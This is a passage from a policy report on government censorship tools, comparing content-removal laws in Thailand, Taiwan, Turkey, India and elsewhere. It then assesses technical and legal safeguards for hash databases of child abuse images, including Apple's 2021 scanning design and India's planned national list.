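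Thailand's list was openly political. WikiLeaks reported that officials had recorded insulting the monarchy as the reason for blocking every site added in 2008. It also claimed that the Thai system had first been promoted as protection against child pornography, but WikiLeaks was campaigning against filters at the time, so that claim needs independent support. Thailand had blocked all of YouTube for several months in 2007 over videos mocking the king, so its government already wanted to suppress such material before 2008.

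The three governments used similar methods and were equally secretive, but the contents of their lists varied with each country's speech laws and who made the decisions. This suggests that a blocklist alone does not produce political censorship. The comparison doesn't show what Thailand would have done without a list. The sample is also small and depends on what sources chose to leak.

### Taiwan's unused law

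Taiwan changed its election law in May 2023 to deal with deepfakes of candidates. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) describes how Article 51-3 works.

1. A candidate who appears in a suspected fake asks the police for a forensic examination.
2. If the police verify that the recording is a deepfake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it. The candidate must send a copy of the demand to the Central Election Commission.
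3. Platforms have two days to comply, and the commission can fine them if they don't.

By May 2026 the commission had not received a single request, although political deepfakes are common in Taiwan. Lin blames the law's narrow design, which covers only candidates, prospective candidates and people involved in recall votes, and only after the official notice of an election, usually 40 to 120 days before the vote. The police may also be unable to determine whether a video is fake. In 2023 they could not prove that a video of the then vice premier entering a hotel room with a woman was fake.

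The Taiwanese case supports the idea that the effort needed to use a tool affects how much it is used, since a tool that required a police laboratory and a candidate's formal request went unused. Laws that impose fewer steps, such as those behind India's request portal, lead to hundreds of thousands of removals. However, Taiwan is also a democracy with strong protection for speech, so the difference could be due to the country rather than the law's design.

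Taiwan's police put pressure on a satirist without using Article 51-3. On 24 July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a former opposition party official, released a video about a cooking-oil scandal in which an imitation of President Lai Ching-te's voice introduces itself as a carcinogen. Wei says that within two days officers came to his home and asked whether he would take it down. The National Police Agency said they had only gone to verify facts. The interior ministry suggested the video might be forgery or defamation, or break data protection law. The video is still online, but the visit shows that a government can use ordinary criminal law to pressure a satirist when its deepfake law doesn't apply.

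### Arrests, old laws and shutdowns

Many governments censor with prison sentences, so hybrid regimes probably don't simply use the easiest tool. Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, searched for laws against false information in 177 countries and found that 80 had passed or amended one between 2010 and 2022. They sorted the provisions by type and by V-Dem's regime categories. The totals below include administrative duties, such as media licensing, which the table does not list separately.

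| Regime type in 2022 | All provisions | Jail sentences and fines | Removal or forced correction | Removal or correction as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracies | 48 | 32 | 10 | 21% |
| Electoral autocracies | 90 | 61 | 18 | 20% |
| Electoral democracies | 38 | 32 | 3 | 8% |
| Liberal democracies | 10 | 7 | 1 | 10% |

Autocracies have 28 of the 32 provisions on removal or correction, so such provisions are largely an autocratic tool. But even in electoral autocracies, the closest match to hybrid regimes, only a fifth of all provisions are of this kind, while two thirds are jail sentences and fines. The table undercounts removal powers because it leaves out general ones such as India's Section 79(3)(b) and Turkey's Article 8/A. It also covers only what laws allow, not what officials do.

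Governments often need no new law. Bradshaw and colleagues note that Iran has jailed journalists for online misinformation under long-standing defamation laws. In June 2021 Nigeria's government suspended Twitter for seven months after the company deleted a post by the president. A bill that would have let the government cut off platforms had been before the senate since 2019 but had not become law. According to *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020), a follow-up to the study of NetzDG copies, Ethiopia's 2020 law against hate speech and disinformation gives platforms 24 hours to remove content but sets no penalty for those that refuse, while users face fines and prison. Egypt chose licensing and put any account with more than 5,000 followers under its media regulator.

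Removing content is also harder than it looks when the platform is foreign and can refuse. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2021) reports that Twitter received about 42,200 takedown requests in the first half of 2020 and complied with 31.2% of them. It also describes an earlier analysis of 100,000 tweets censored between 2013 and 2015, which concluded that hiding the tweets did not stop them from reaching a wider audience. India and Turkey have since made it much harder for platforms to refuse, so these figures are a poor guide to what happens there now.

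Removal tools can still let governments censor in ways that arrests do not. An arrest takes police time, needs a charge and creates a prisoner whom supporters and foreign governments can name. A single Turkish order can hide well over a hundred accounts, many of them with a few thousand followers or fewer. Few governments would prosecute all of those people, so the tool probably extends censorship to minor critics. For a regime that still has to win elections, secrecy may matter as much as saving effort. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that such regimes need to justify controls on information, and a government doesn't have to justify deleting a post if nobody hears about the deletion.

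### Measurements before and after

The best-designed study of a speech law's effect concerns Hong Kong's national security law, which combines criminal penalties with a removal power. China imposed the law on 30 June 2020, with broad offences of secession and subversion. Rules issued that July let the police order platforms and service providers to remove messages they considered a threat to national security. In the first six months, the police made at least 100 arrests under the law, at least 24 of them involving speech charges. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) took archived tweets from 2019 and checked in 2021 whether the posts and accounts were still public. They did the same for a control group of users sampled at random from the same archives.

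Hong Kong users were over a third more likely than the control group to have deleted or restricted their accounts, and more than twice as likely to have deleted old posts. A comparison of about 7 million tweets by 1,500 Hong Kong users with 8 million by 1,500 others, from 2019 to mid-2022, also found that the Hong Kong users wrote less and less about subjects censored in mainland China.

The deletions are stronger evidence than the drop in political talk, which would probably have happened anyway after the mass protests of 2019. The second sample also leaves out people who had deleted their accounts before the researchers collected it. Hong Kong is not a hybrid regime, and the study cannot separate fear of arrest from the effect of the new removal power. But the researchers attribute the missing posts to users deleting them out of fear of the law. If they are right, officials did not have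 to find those posts first, and the threat of arrest may silence critics with less effort than removal orders do.

Evidence from Turkey hints that arrests and post removals can replace each other. Wang and Mayer describe research by Tanash and colleagues, who found that Turkish users deleted many old tweets and wrote fewer sensitive ones after the failed coup of 2016 and the thousands of arrests that followed. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* notes that the same group later reported a decline in government censorship of tweets, perhaps because there was less to remove. The substitution did not last, since by 2025 Turkish judges were ordering both arrests and mass account blocks in the same week.

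*ICLab* (2019), a system for testing internet censorship, repeatedly checked fixed lists of addresses in many countries for almost two years. It found a sharp rise in blocking in Turkey around the end of April 2017, shortly after a referendum that increased the president's powers. Most of the blocked sites had previously carried pornography or other sexual content, but after the rise many more were news sites. The blocking powers dated from 2007 and 2015, so a new tool cannot explain the change, though the existing powers did allow the government to act within weeks.

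Evidence on removal laws is weaker. Mchangama and Alkiviadou report that, according to a senior communications official in Vietnam, the success rate of takedown requests in some areas rose from 20–30% to 80–90% after the Cybersecurity Law. An increase this large is plausible for a law with a 24-hour deadline, but the ministry had an interest in showing that its law worked, and there is no comparison group.

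Mchangama and Alkiviadou also suggest that NetzDG and its imitations pushed platforms to tighten their own rules. Facebook's removals for hate speech rose from 2.5 million in the first quarter of 2018 to 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020. Over roughly the same period, the share its software found before any user complained rose from 38% to more than 90%. Better detection could account for most of the increase, regardless of what the laws required.

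None of these studies isolates the effect of acquiring a removal tool. Doing so would require records of political removals from before and after each law, in countries that adopted similar laws in different years. Platforms hold much of this data, and the governments that censor most are the least likely to publish theirs.

### Copies of the German law

Evidence that the tools spread from one country to another comes mostly from the two studies of NetzDG, which set a 24-hour deadline for removing plainly illegal posts. Jacob Mchangama, a Danish free speech advocate, wrote both with colleagues at the think tank Justitia. The first study identified 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar laws since 2017, and the second raised the total to 25, not counting the EU. Freedom House, an American group, rated nine of the 25 "not free", twelve "partly free" and four "free".

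The total of 25 countries overstates how many copied Germany's law, NetzDG. Officials in nine of the first 13 countries and four of the next 11 cited it, so the studies found explicit references in about half of the 25. The evidence linking the others to it ranges from suggestive to weak. Nigeria and Cambodia count as indirect cases because their drafters looked at Singapore's law, and Singapore's government had referred to Germany's. Cambodia had started work on its bill in 2010, seven years before NetzDG existed. Only seven of the first 13 countries had a law in force when the first study appeared.

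The table compares five of the laws with the original, as the two studies describe them.

| | Deadline | Who can start a removal | What platforms must remove | Cited NetzDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | 24 hours, or 7 days in harder cases | Any user | Listed criminal offences | |
| Venezuela, 2017 | 6 hours from publication | No notice needed | Hatred, including on political grounds | Yes |
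| Malaysia, 2018 | "Immediately" | A court | News that is wholly or partly false | Yes |
| Vietnam, 2018 | 24 hours | A ministry | Propaganda against the state, insults to leaders | No |
| Singapore, 2019 | None fixed | A minister | False statements of fact | Yes |
| Turkey, 2020 | 48 hours | A user or a court | Breaches of privacy and personal rights, among others | Yes |

Several governments passed laws that put pressure on platforms as Germany's NetzDG did, but without its limits on the content covered. NetzDG applied to offences already in the German criminal code. Mchangama and Fiss found that several of the newer laws went beyond existing national restrictions on speech. In Vietnam and Russia, government bodies notify platforms of illegal content, and no independent body reviews their decisions.

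Some officials cited Germany's NetzDG law for things it does not contain. Malaysia's communications minister defended a ban on fake news by saying that Germany had an "anti-fake news law", although NetzDG does not cover false news as such. Before Venezuela's law passed, a senior official of its constituent assembly praised Germany for making Twitter and Facebook delete offensive messages. The Venezuelan law allowed prison sentences of 10 to 20 years for users, a penalty NetzDG does not include.

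Russia is the clearest case of borrowing a justification. Less than two weeks after Germany adopted NetzDG, members of Russia's ruling party submitted a bill with a 24-hour deadline, citing the German law as a precedent. But Russian prosecutors had been able to block political sites without a court since early 2014. The bill gave the government another way to pressure social networks, which it could already block.

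Turkey probably gained some real power from the German example. A government spokesperson said that "we looked at Germany as our starting point". Turkey's 2020 law made large foreign platforms appoint local representatives who answer for legal matters, and Germany's NetzDG also requires networks to name someone in the country who can receive legal papers. Turkey added a sanction the German law lacks: slowing a platform's traffic until it is almost unusable. Turkey already had a regulator and courts that ordered removals, and the new law gave them power over companies that could previously ignore them.

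In their first study, Mchangama and his co-authors acknowledge that several of the countries already had harsh restrictions and could have tightened them without a German model. In the second, they call it misleading to blame Germany for authoritarian laws. According to *The Digital Berlin Wall*, The Future of Free Speech's summary of the second study, governments copied NetzDG for "cover and legitimacy". This is a weaker claim than saying that NetzDG caused the censorship, and it fits the evidence better.

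Bradshaw and colleagues found the same pattern among misinformation laws. Sixteen countries passed such a law between 2010 and 2015, and 75 did between 2016 and 2022. The researchers reviewed 57 earlier studies for explanations. Western influence appeared in nine, governments' desire to control information in 25 and revelations about harm on platforms in 26. These counts reflect what scholars chose to write about, so they are a poor measure of how strong each cause was. The surge also followed the 2016 American election and included laws passed in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, so its timing cannot show how much NetzDG contributed.

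Courts and elections determined what happened to several of the copied laws. France's Constitutional Council struck down much of a similar law in June 2020 because its short deadlines and heavy penalties would encourage platforms to remove anything users reported. Malaysia repealed its law in 2019 after a change of government. Kyrgyzstan's president sent a bill back to parliament for review on human rights grounds. In Pakistan, a coalition of technology companies threatened to leave, and the government promised to consult the companies on its new rules.

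### Legal transplants

Comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether a borrowed rule has the same effect in its new country. Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, denied that a society's law is closely connected to the society. On this view, countries regularly borrow rules, even from very different countries, so a German deadline appearing in Venezuelan law would not be surprising.

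Legrand, in *A Impossibilidade de "Transplantes Jurídicos"*, the Portuguese version of a 1997 article, replied that legal transplants do not happen, because countries can borrow a rule's words and ideas but each legal culture makes a different rule out of them. Part of this dispute is about the word "transplant", since someone can accept both that countries copy legal texts and that the texts work differently afterwards. By Legrand's argument, a similar deadline in two removal laws does not prove that the laws are similar.

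In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), Otto Kahn-Freund, a German-born labour lawyer who taught at Oxford, placed legal rules on a scale between a carburettor, which works in any car of the same type, and a kidney, which a new body may reject. He argued that climate and custom now mattered less, and political power more, to whether a rule would work in a new country. He said lawmakers should ask "who has planted the roots and who cultivates the garden", which is the more useful question for this subject. He also warned that copying becomes an abuse when lawmakers ignore the political setting of the original.

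Kahn-Freund worried that laws borrowed from one country would fail in another. His main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed American rules on unions and strikes that did not suit British workplaces. Removal laws raise a different problem, because some of their parts are much easier to transfer than others. Any government with a regulator can use a 24-hour deadline backed by a fine. Independent courts and a prosecutor who will not act on a minister's behalf are much harder to import. A country can therefore copy the deadline without the safeguards that restrained it, and the result may serve its government very well.

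### The UN Cybercrime Convention

A treaty can spread legal powers more widely than countries copying each other's laws, because it obliges its members to adopt them. Russia initiated the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the final treaty deals with crimes such as hacking and fraud. It also requires members to criminalise child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent, but it does not require them to block or remove anything.

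The treaty is relevant to censorship because of its rules on evidence. Members must be able to seize stored data and collect traffic data, and must help each other obtain electronic evidence of "serious crimes", defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Turkey's offence of insulting the president carries up to four years, so it would qualify if Turkey became a party. Turkish prosecutors could then ask another member for data that identifies an anonymous critic.

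The treaty contains safeguards against this. Article 6 rules out any interpretation that would permit the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. A state may refuse to help if it has good reason to believe that a request is meant to punish someone for political opinions, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. Human rights groups and technology companies object that the treaty leaves most other protections to each country's law. Whether a request is refused also depends on the state that receives it. Germany would probably turn down the Turkish request, but a government with a similar law of its own might not.

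The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, reported that the first 72 signatories included Iran and North Korea as well as their adversaries. The Record reported that the United States did not sign and was still reviewing the text.

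Indonesia signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in September 2026 (Lai, 2026, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*). By October the treaty had 95 signatories, according to a Russian prosecution official quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam (*95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng*, 2026). Ratification has been slower. Azerbaijan ratified on 15 April 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*), and Vietnam was the third state to ratify (Viet Nam News, *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*).

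The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force, so it cannot have caused any censorship. Its effect will depend partly on rules that states are still negotiating. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how far non-governmental groups may take part in the conference that will oversee the treaty, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. Another meeting, in January 2027, is to consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as a new chance for Russia to advance its information-control agenda, since it could ask again for the speech offences it failed to get the first time. Anjum and Abdalla are also concerned about proposals to restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Under such a rule, a rights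 group could attend the conference but might not be allowed to describe how a named government had used the treaty against its critics.

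## Technical safeguards on hash databases

A government that copies another country's removal law can leave out the court oversight that restrained it, but engineers can build some safeguards into the hash database itself. In 2021 Apple designed a system that used most of the known safeguards. Each would face a hard test in a country where one ministry runs the list, licenses the platforms and appoints the auditor. India could come close to that arrangement, because in October 2026 its Supreme Court ordered a national hash database for CSAM and looked to the Sahyog portal to provide it.

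### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The plan was voluntary, because American law requires companies to report such material once they know of it but not to search for it, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains. Most companies match images on their own servers, where they can see every picture. Apple wanted to find the listed images without being able to see the rest of a user's library.

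1. Apple collects hashes from child-protection organisations. It keeps a hash only if at least two organisations, in countries under different governments, have submitted it. It then encrypts the list and installs the same copy on every phone.
2. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes a 96-bit perceptual hash with a program called NeuralHash and compares it with the encrypted list. The encryption hides the result from the phone and its owner.
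3. The phone attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo, containing the result and a low-resolution copy.
4. Once an account has about 30 matching photos, Apple's servers can open the vouchers for those photos and no others.
5. A second hashing program, which Apple keeps secret, checks the copies again. If they still match, an employee looks at them, and if they show abuse Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

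Critics objected within days, and more than 90 rights groups signed an open letter asking Apple to drop the plan. They argued that because the matching works the same way for any picture, governments would demand that Apple also search for protest photographs or banned symbols, and Apple could no longer reply that it had no way to do so.

Apple answered that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". It also said that, under its design, a hash from only one government's organisation would fail the two-country rule, and an employee who saw a protest photograph would not report it.

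The design of a hash database is a better safeguard against political censorship than a company's promise to refuse government demands. A company with employees in a country can't guarantee that it will refuse every demand from that country's government. On 17 September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting guide by Alexei Navalny's team from their Russian app stores after Russian officials reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

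Apple had already postponed the photo plan two weeks earlier, and it abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 its head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Critics had made nearly the same argument. The decision also had a drawback for victims, and in December 2024 a survivor sued Apple for failing to use the system it had designed.

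### Auditing the entries

An auditor can open the files behind a list and check that each one belongs there. In the largest published check of this kind, conducted in the United States in 2023, NCMEC hired Concentrix to review the 538,922 files on its list (325,885 videos and 213,037 images). Two teams reviewed the files separately over three months. They judged 99.99% to be verified CSAM, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*. About 54 files were therefore not verified, or between 27 and 81 allowing for rounding.

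British inspectors have mostly checked how the staff work. In 2022 the board of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs the British list, asked four inspectors under a retired High Court judge, Sir Mark Hedley, to check whether decisions on hash images and web addresses were consistent. They also sampled older decisions and reviewed how the charity handles complaints. They found its work essential, according to the IWF's *IWF of ‘prime importance’ in fight against growing threat*. Before an entry reaches the list, a person grades the image and a separate team reviews the gradings. The IWF assessed 514,831 abuse images and videos this way in 2025.

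In an earlier British audit, Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, examined whether the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) respected free expression and privacy. He concluded that its core work was entirely consistent with human rights law and made nine recommendations, according to the IWF's *IWF audited on human rights* (2014). The charity's remit has also narrowed, and by the time of its *Independent Inspection Report 2019* (2019) it no longer dealt with criminally obscene images of adults.

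Audits are good at finding honest mistakes, but a low error rate is weak evidence against deliberate ones. The 54 or so doubtful files on the American list were probably borderline cases, and nothing suggests that any were political. But the error rate would have been the same if all of them had been famous protest photographs.

Sampling makes planted entries easier to miss. Suppose a ministry adds 50 news photographs to a list of 500,000, and an auditor checks 10,000 files (2%) at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the 50 is about 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%. Even if the auditor finds one, they can still truthfully report an error rate of 0.01%. An audit meant to detect censorship therefore has to cover the whole list and describe every entry that doesn't belong.

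Even in a full audit, auditors will approve an abuse image that someone has altered to share its hash with a news photograph. They also can't open files that the list's operator has deleted.

An audit offers little protection if the ministry appoints the auditor. NCMEC also chose its own auditor, and the reviewers worked in NCMEC's office with NCMEC's software, although their site director reported that NCMEC did not direct their decisions. A ministry could copy this procedure and hire a firm that depends on government contracts. Journalists couldn't check the result, since opening the files would be a crime. An auditor that the ministry can't choose or pay would be harder to control. INHOPE, the international network of abuse hotlines, audited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, in 2018, according to the foundation's *Audits and inspections*. A similar foreign network could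 audit a state list.

### Two suppliers under different governments

Apple's two-country rule stops a government from adding an entry alone. A Turkish ministry could submit the cartoon that got LeMan into trouble, but the hash would not enter the database unless an organisation under another government had also submitted it.

Under this rule, an image stays off the list if only one organisation has seen it, as is usually the case with new abuse images. If one organisation has a million hashes, another has 800,000 and they share 500,000, phones would look for only 500,000 of the 1.3 million known images. The delay in listing new images matters most to abused children in the first days, when the fewest copies exist.

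Requiring two suppliers to submit the same hash works only if they judge images independently. Organisations exchange hashes to find more material, so one organisation's mistake can spread to another and look like a separate submission. Two governments may also want to ban the same picture. Russia and Belarus could easily agree to ban a list of opposition symbols, and many governments would agree to ban pictures of a same-sex wedding.

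In the test country, the ministry would either not adopt the rule or satisfy its wording with two domestic bodies. India already has two candidates, which are separate organisations but belong to the same state. Its national child-rights commission sends its own takedown requests, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Indian regulatory environment & judicial proactiveness in tackling child sexual abuse content*, and the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre (I4C) runs Sahyog. The rule protects users only where a company with one worldwide list, like Apple, can insist on it.

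### A minimum number of matches

A threshold on the number of matches protects people whose innocent photos happen to match. Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches. Even if the real rate were much worse, at one in a million, a user with a million photos would expect only one false match. The chance of at least *t* false matches can be calculated with the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events.

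| Matches needed before anyone looks | Chance of wrongly flagging this user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 30 | Far below 1 in a trillion |

Apple aimed to keep the yearly risk of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. A threshold of 30 matches would meet that target even for a library of five million photos. But the formula assumes that false matches are unrelated. If one photo in a burst of 40 nearly identical shots falsely matches, all 40 may match, which is one reason the last two checks in Apple's design mattered.

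Apple's design enforced the 30-match threshold with mathematics rather than a company rule. To require two matches, a system can hide the key needed to view them as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and let each matching photo reveal one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so one match reveals nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require 30 matches, the system uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine. With only 12 matches, an employee could not recover the key.

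A threshold does not protect against images deliberately added to the list. Supporters of a banned movement share the same posters and photographs in group chats, so if a government listed these, many supporters would have 30 of them on their phones. The most committed would pass the threshold first, which would help the government find organisers.

It also has no role in filters that block uploads, because they act on the first match. Most removal systems work that way, including the one Turkey's new law will probably produce. A ministry that only wants to keep a picture off social media doesn't need to identify anyone.

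### Proof that everyone has the same list

A government could ask a company to send a special hash list to the phones of a few hundred activists. Apple planned to prevent this by publishing a fingerprint of the encrypted list, a short code that changes if even one entry changes. Each phone would show the fingerprint of its own copy, so users could compare it with the published one. This check would reveal a separate list sent to one person or one country, but it would not detect a bad entry on everyone's list.

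Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer designed three further checks in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). Kulshrestha and Mayer had built a system similar to Apple's before Apple announced it, and had warned in 2021 that the technology was dangerous.

- Outside groups certify the list cryptographically, so users can verify that those groups approved the version in use.
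- The operator proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is.
- Users eventually learn if a false match exposed their photos.

Proof that a particular picture is not on the list is the most useful of these safeguards against censorship. A newspaper could ask for such proof about its front-page photograph, and an operator that had listed the photograph couldn't produce a valid one. The operator would have to refuse, which would give the newspaper reason to suspect that the photograph was listed. But this works only if someone thinks to ask about the picture, and nobody would have asked about the reel of a student complaining about an airport opening.

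In the test country, the ministry would choose the groups that certify the list and could make it illegal to answer a newspaper's request. The checks are also much weaker when matching happens on a company's servers, as it does on most platforms, because the company can publish the fingerprint of one list and run another, and users have no copy to compare. Scheffler and her co-authors accept that technology alone can't determine who should be trusted to fill the list.

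### Separate systems for separate harms

Keeping child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images on separate lists, each with its own staff, prevents the easiest way of repurposing them. An official who wants to block a protest photograph can't slip it into a list whose reviewers handle only child abuse, and a new list for protests would need its own staff, budget and perhaps law. Separate lists also leave clearer evidence of misuse, because a platform would know which list produced a match.

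Britain keeps even its two CSAM lists, the charity's and the police's Child Abuse Image Database, separate. The charity has needed specific permission to pass police hashes to companies. At the time of the public inquiry into child sexual abuse, it could share them with six American companies but with none in Britain, according to IICSA's *Preventing access to indecent images of children*. That restriction probably meant that some images went undetected.

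Russia shows that separate lists achieve little when one agency holds them all. Roskomnadzor's separate register for political material did not slow political blocking. In the test country, one ministry would run every list and would need little more than another database to add a second list.

Separation works when the people who manage the CSAM list have no authority to remove other content, and the officials who do have that authority can't change the list. India's planned database may fail on both points.

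### India's national database

In 2024, the Supreme Court of India held in *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish*, a case brought by a network of child-protection groups, that platforms lose their safe harbour unless they both remove CSAM and report it at once to the police. In August 2026, the court found serious lapses in how platforms had complied (2026 INSC 1149, Justices J. B. Pardiwala and K. Vinod Chandran).

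The earlier judgment also explains why India wants a list of web addresses as well as hashes. It cited a news report of sellers on social media who charged between 40 and 5,000 rupees for links to abuse material, without sending the files themselves. Hash matching can detect an uploaded file but not a link to a file stored elsewhere.

The court told the central government to create the database (LiveLaw, *Supreme Court Directs Union To Create National Database On Child Sexual Exploitation*, 2026) and to write the guidelines, which must include safeguards against wrongful deletion (Outlook India, *SC Rejects Blanket Internet Curbs On Children, Orders Stronger Online Safety Framework*, 2026).

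- **Known and unknown origin.** The procedure differs depending on whether the origin of the material is known. If "origin" means the person who posted it, the distinction probably decides whether there is anyone to notify.
- **Notice and grievance.** The order calls for proper notice and a way to complain.
- **Limits on use.** It requires additional safeguards for how officials and platforms use the list.

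According to Scroll, X argued that Sahyog gives users no chance to defend themselves or appeal. If the guidelines give those rights to someone whose file matches the CSAM list, a person accused of sharing abuse images would have more protection than a person who posted a joke about the prime minister.

A right to complain also works differently for a hash than for a post. A user whose photo is removed can explain what it showed, but its hash may block copies for thousands of people, so a successful complaint has to remove the hash from the list as well as restore the photo. The counter-terrorism database does not guarantee this.

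The court wrote that its expectations of Sahyog were "much more than what it is, as of now, capable of doing", according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). I4C, which runs the portal, had already met platforms about CSAM reporting in January 2025. Lawyers for Meta, Google, LinkedIn, Telegram and Reddit attended when the Delhi High Court (2025) considered I4C's status report on the portal that spring. Most of the companies that would use the database therefore already know the portal.

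The government is writing the guidelines that will determine who controls the entries. If I4C manages the database through Sahyog, the Home Ministry will run the list. India doesn't license platforms as Malaysia does, but the threat of losing safe harbour gives officials similar leverage, and the order also discusses heavy fines for persistent failures. The government would also choose any auditor, unless the court decides otherwise.

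In the same order, however, the court rejected blanket age limits on internet access and held that going online is a fundamental right for children as well as adults (Fathima and Chandrashekar, 2026, *Supreme Court calls internet access a fundamental right for children*). A different bench, led by the Chief Justice, had paused the challenges to Sahyog in July, The Wire reported in *Supreme Court stays HC proceedings challenging legality of Sahyog portal*. Less than three months later, Pardiwala and Chandran's order gave the portal a prospective new task while nobody could challenge its legality in a High Court.

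The court adjourned the case for about a month so that the government could report further steps (Hindustan Times, *SC to issue orders on preventive steps taken by Centre*, 2026). Fathima and Chandrashekar give 10 December 2026 as the date of the next hearing. In *From First Click To Final Justice* (2026), Rachna Tyagi, a lawyer for the groups that brought the case, welcomed the order as a move towards enforceable accountability.

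### What children gain and what the portal adds

The database could help abused children a great deal, and there are strong reasons to build it soon. A hash can block copies of an image that the police never see. Foreign lists probably miss material that circulates mainly in Indian languages or on Indian apps, and smaller Indian platforms may not use any list. A shared list of web addresses would also help against people who sell links to the material.

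The reasons for creating a national hash list are weaker reasons for putting it on Sahyog. A notice sent through the portal now leads one platform to remove one post and, under the February 2026 rules, look for exact copies on its own service. A national hash list would make every participating platform block the same file, including copies uploaded later. If officials could move an item from a notice to the list, a police officer's objection to a video could become a nationwide ban on it. The court ordered the list only for CSAM, but officials could widen it later by circular, as they widened access to Section 79(3)(b).

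Connecting Sahyog to the national CSAM list could also make the portal harder to shut down. A British judge counted BT's existing abuse-image filter as a reason to order new blocks. Once Sahyog carries the list, any court asked to shut it down will have to consider the effect on children, and the government will certainly raise the point.

While India sets up its own body to handle abuse images, it could require smaller platforms to match uploads against the American and British lists, as large platforms already do. This would help protect children during the delay, which supporters of Sahyog can fairly raise as an objection, since abuse images will spread while officials build a separate system. Detection depends on the quality of the list and on platforms checking uploads against it, and neither requires the portal that the police use for political posts.

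A separate body would also make the other safeguards possible. It could have two reviewers check each file, let a foreign hotline network audit the whole list, and publish the number of entries and successful complaints. The Home Ministry could submit material like any police force but could not add entries itself. The government could still appoint the wrong people to run the body, but adding a protest video to the list would then require the cooperation of staff whose only job is to recognise child abuse, and any of them could see that it didn't belong there.

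## Legal safeguards and what happens when courts are weak

A separate Indian body for abuse images would still need a law that limits what it can list and a judge who can overrule it. Lawyers and rights groups have worked out in some detail what such a law should contain. It is less clear how much those rules would help where judges approve whatever the government sends them.

### What the standards require

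Most of the standards come from the Council of Europe and the United Nations special rapporteurs on freedom of expression. The Council is an organisation of 46 states that adopts non-binding recommendations, and the rapporteurs are independent experts. In 2015 digital rights groups added the Manila Principles, which cover when platforms and internet providers should have to restrict what their users post. In an opinion attached to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque drew on the European texts to list eleven minimum criteria for laws that allow websites to be blocked.

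| Safeguard | Where it appears | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of clearly defined categories | UN rapporteur's 2011 report, Pinto de Albuquerque | Russian prosecutors treated reports about protesters' trials as calls to protest |
| A decision by a court or independent body | Manila Principles, Council of Europe (2008) | Roskomnadzor blocked three opposition sites at a prosecutor's request |
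| Notice to the author, with reasons | Pinto de Albuquerque | An Indian news company lost its Facebook page without seeing the police notice |
| Appeal to a judge | Pinto de Albuquerque, Council of Europe (2016) | Russian judges checked only whether officials had stayed within their powers |
| Publication of orders and their legal basis | Council of Europe (2016) | Turkey withheld even the number of blocked sites |
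| An expiry date | Pinto de Albuquerque | Turkish blocks meant for the days before an election had no time limit |
| Independence from ministers | Council of Europe (2008), for whoever reviews the block | Turkish ministries request blocks and the state regulator orders them |

Standards differ on when a judge must be involved. Under the Manila Principles, nobody may require a platform to restrict content without a court order. The Council of Europe's 2008 recommendation accepts a decision by a national authority if an independent tribunal or regulator can review it. The Manila rule would forbid many of the EU's one-hour orders against terrorist content, which need not come from a judge. It would also delay the removal of abuse images, for which a prompt review after removal is probably enough. It suits political speech better, because a news report may be worthless by the time a judge restores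 it.

States should not publish the addresses of abuse sites, but they can still publish the number of entries on a blocklist, the legal ground for blocking and the body that decided. For ordinary blocks, the 2016 recommendation also calls for publishing the names of the sites, the reasons and any court order. When the member states adopted it, Russia reserved the right not to follow the part on national implementation.

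These texts give little guidance on who should run a blocklist. Pinto de Albuquerque preferred a single blocking authority because the law becomes unpredictable when many bodies can issue orders. Turkey's experience supports that view, since more than thirty bodies there can order or request blocks. But Russia gave most of the work to one regulator, which made political blocking easier.

### Ahmet Yıldırım and Google Sites

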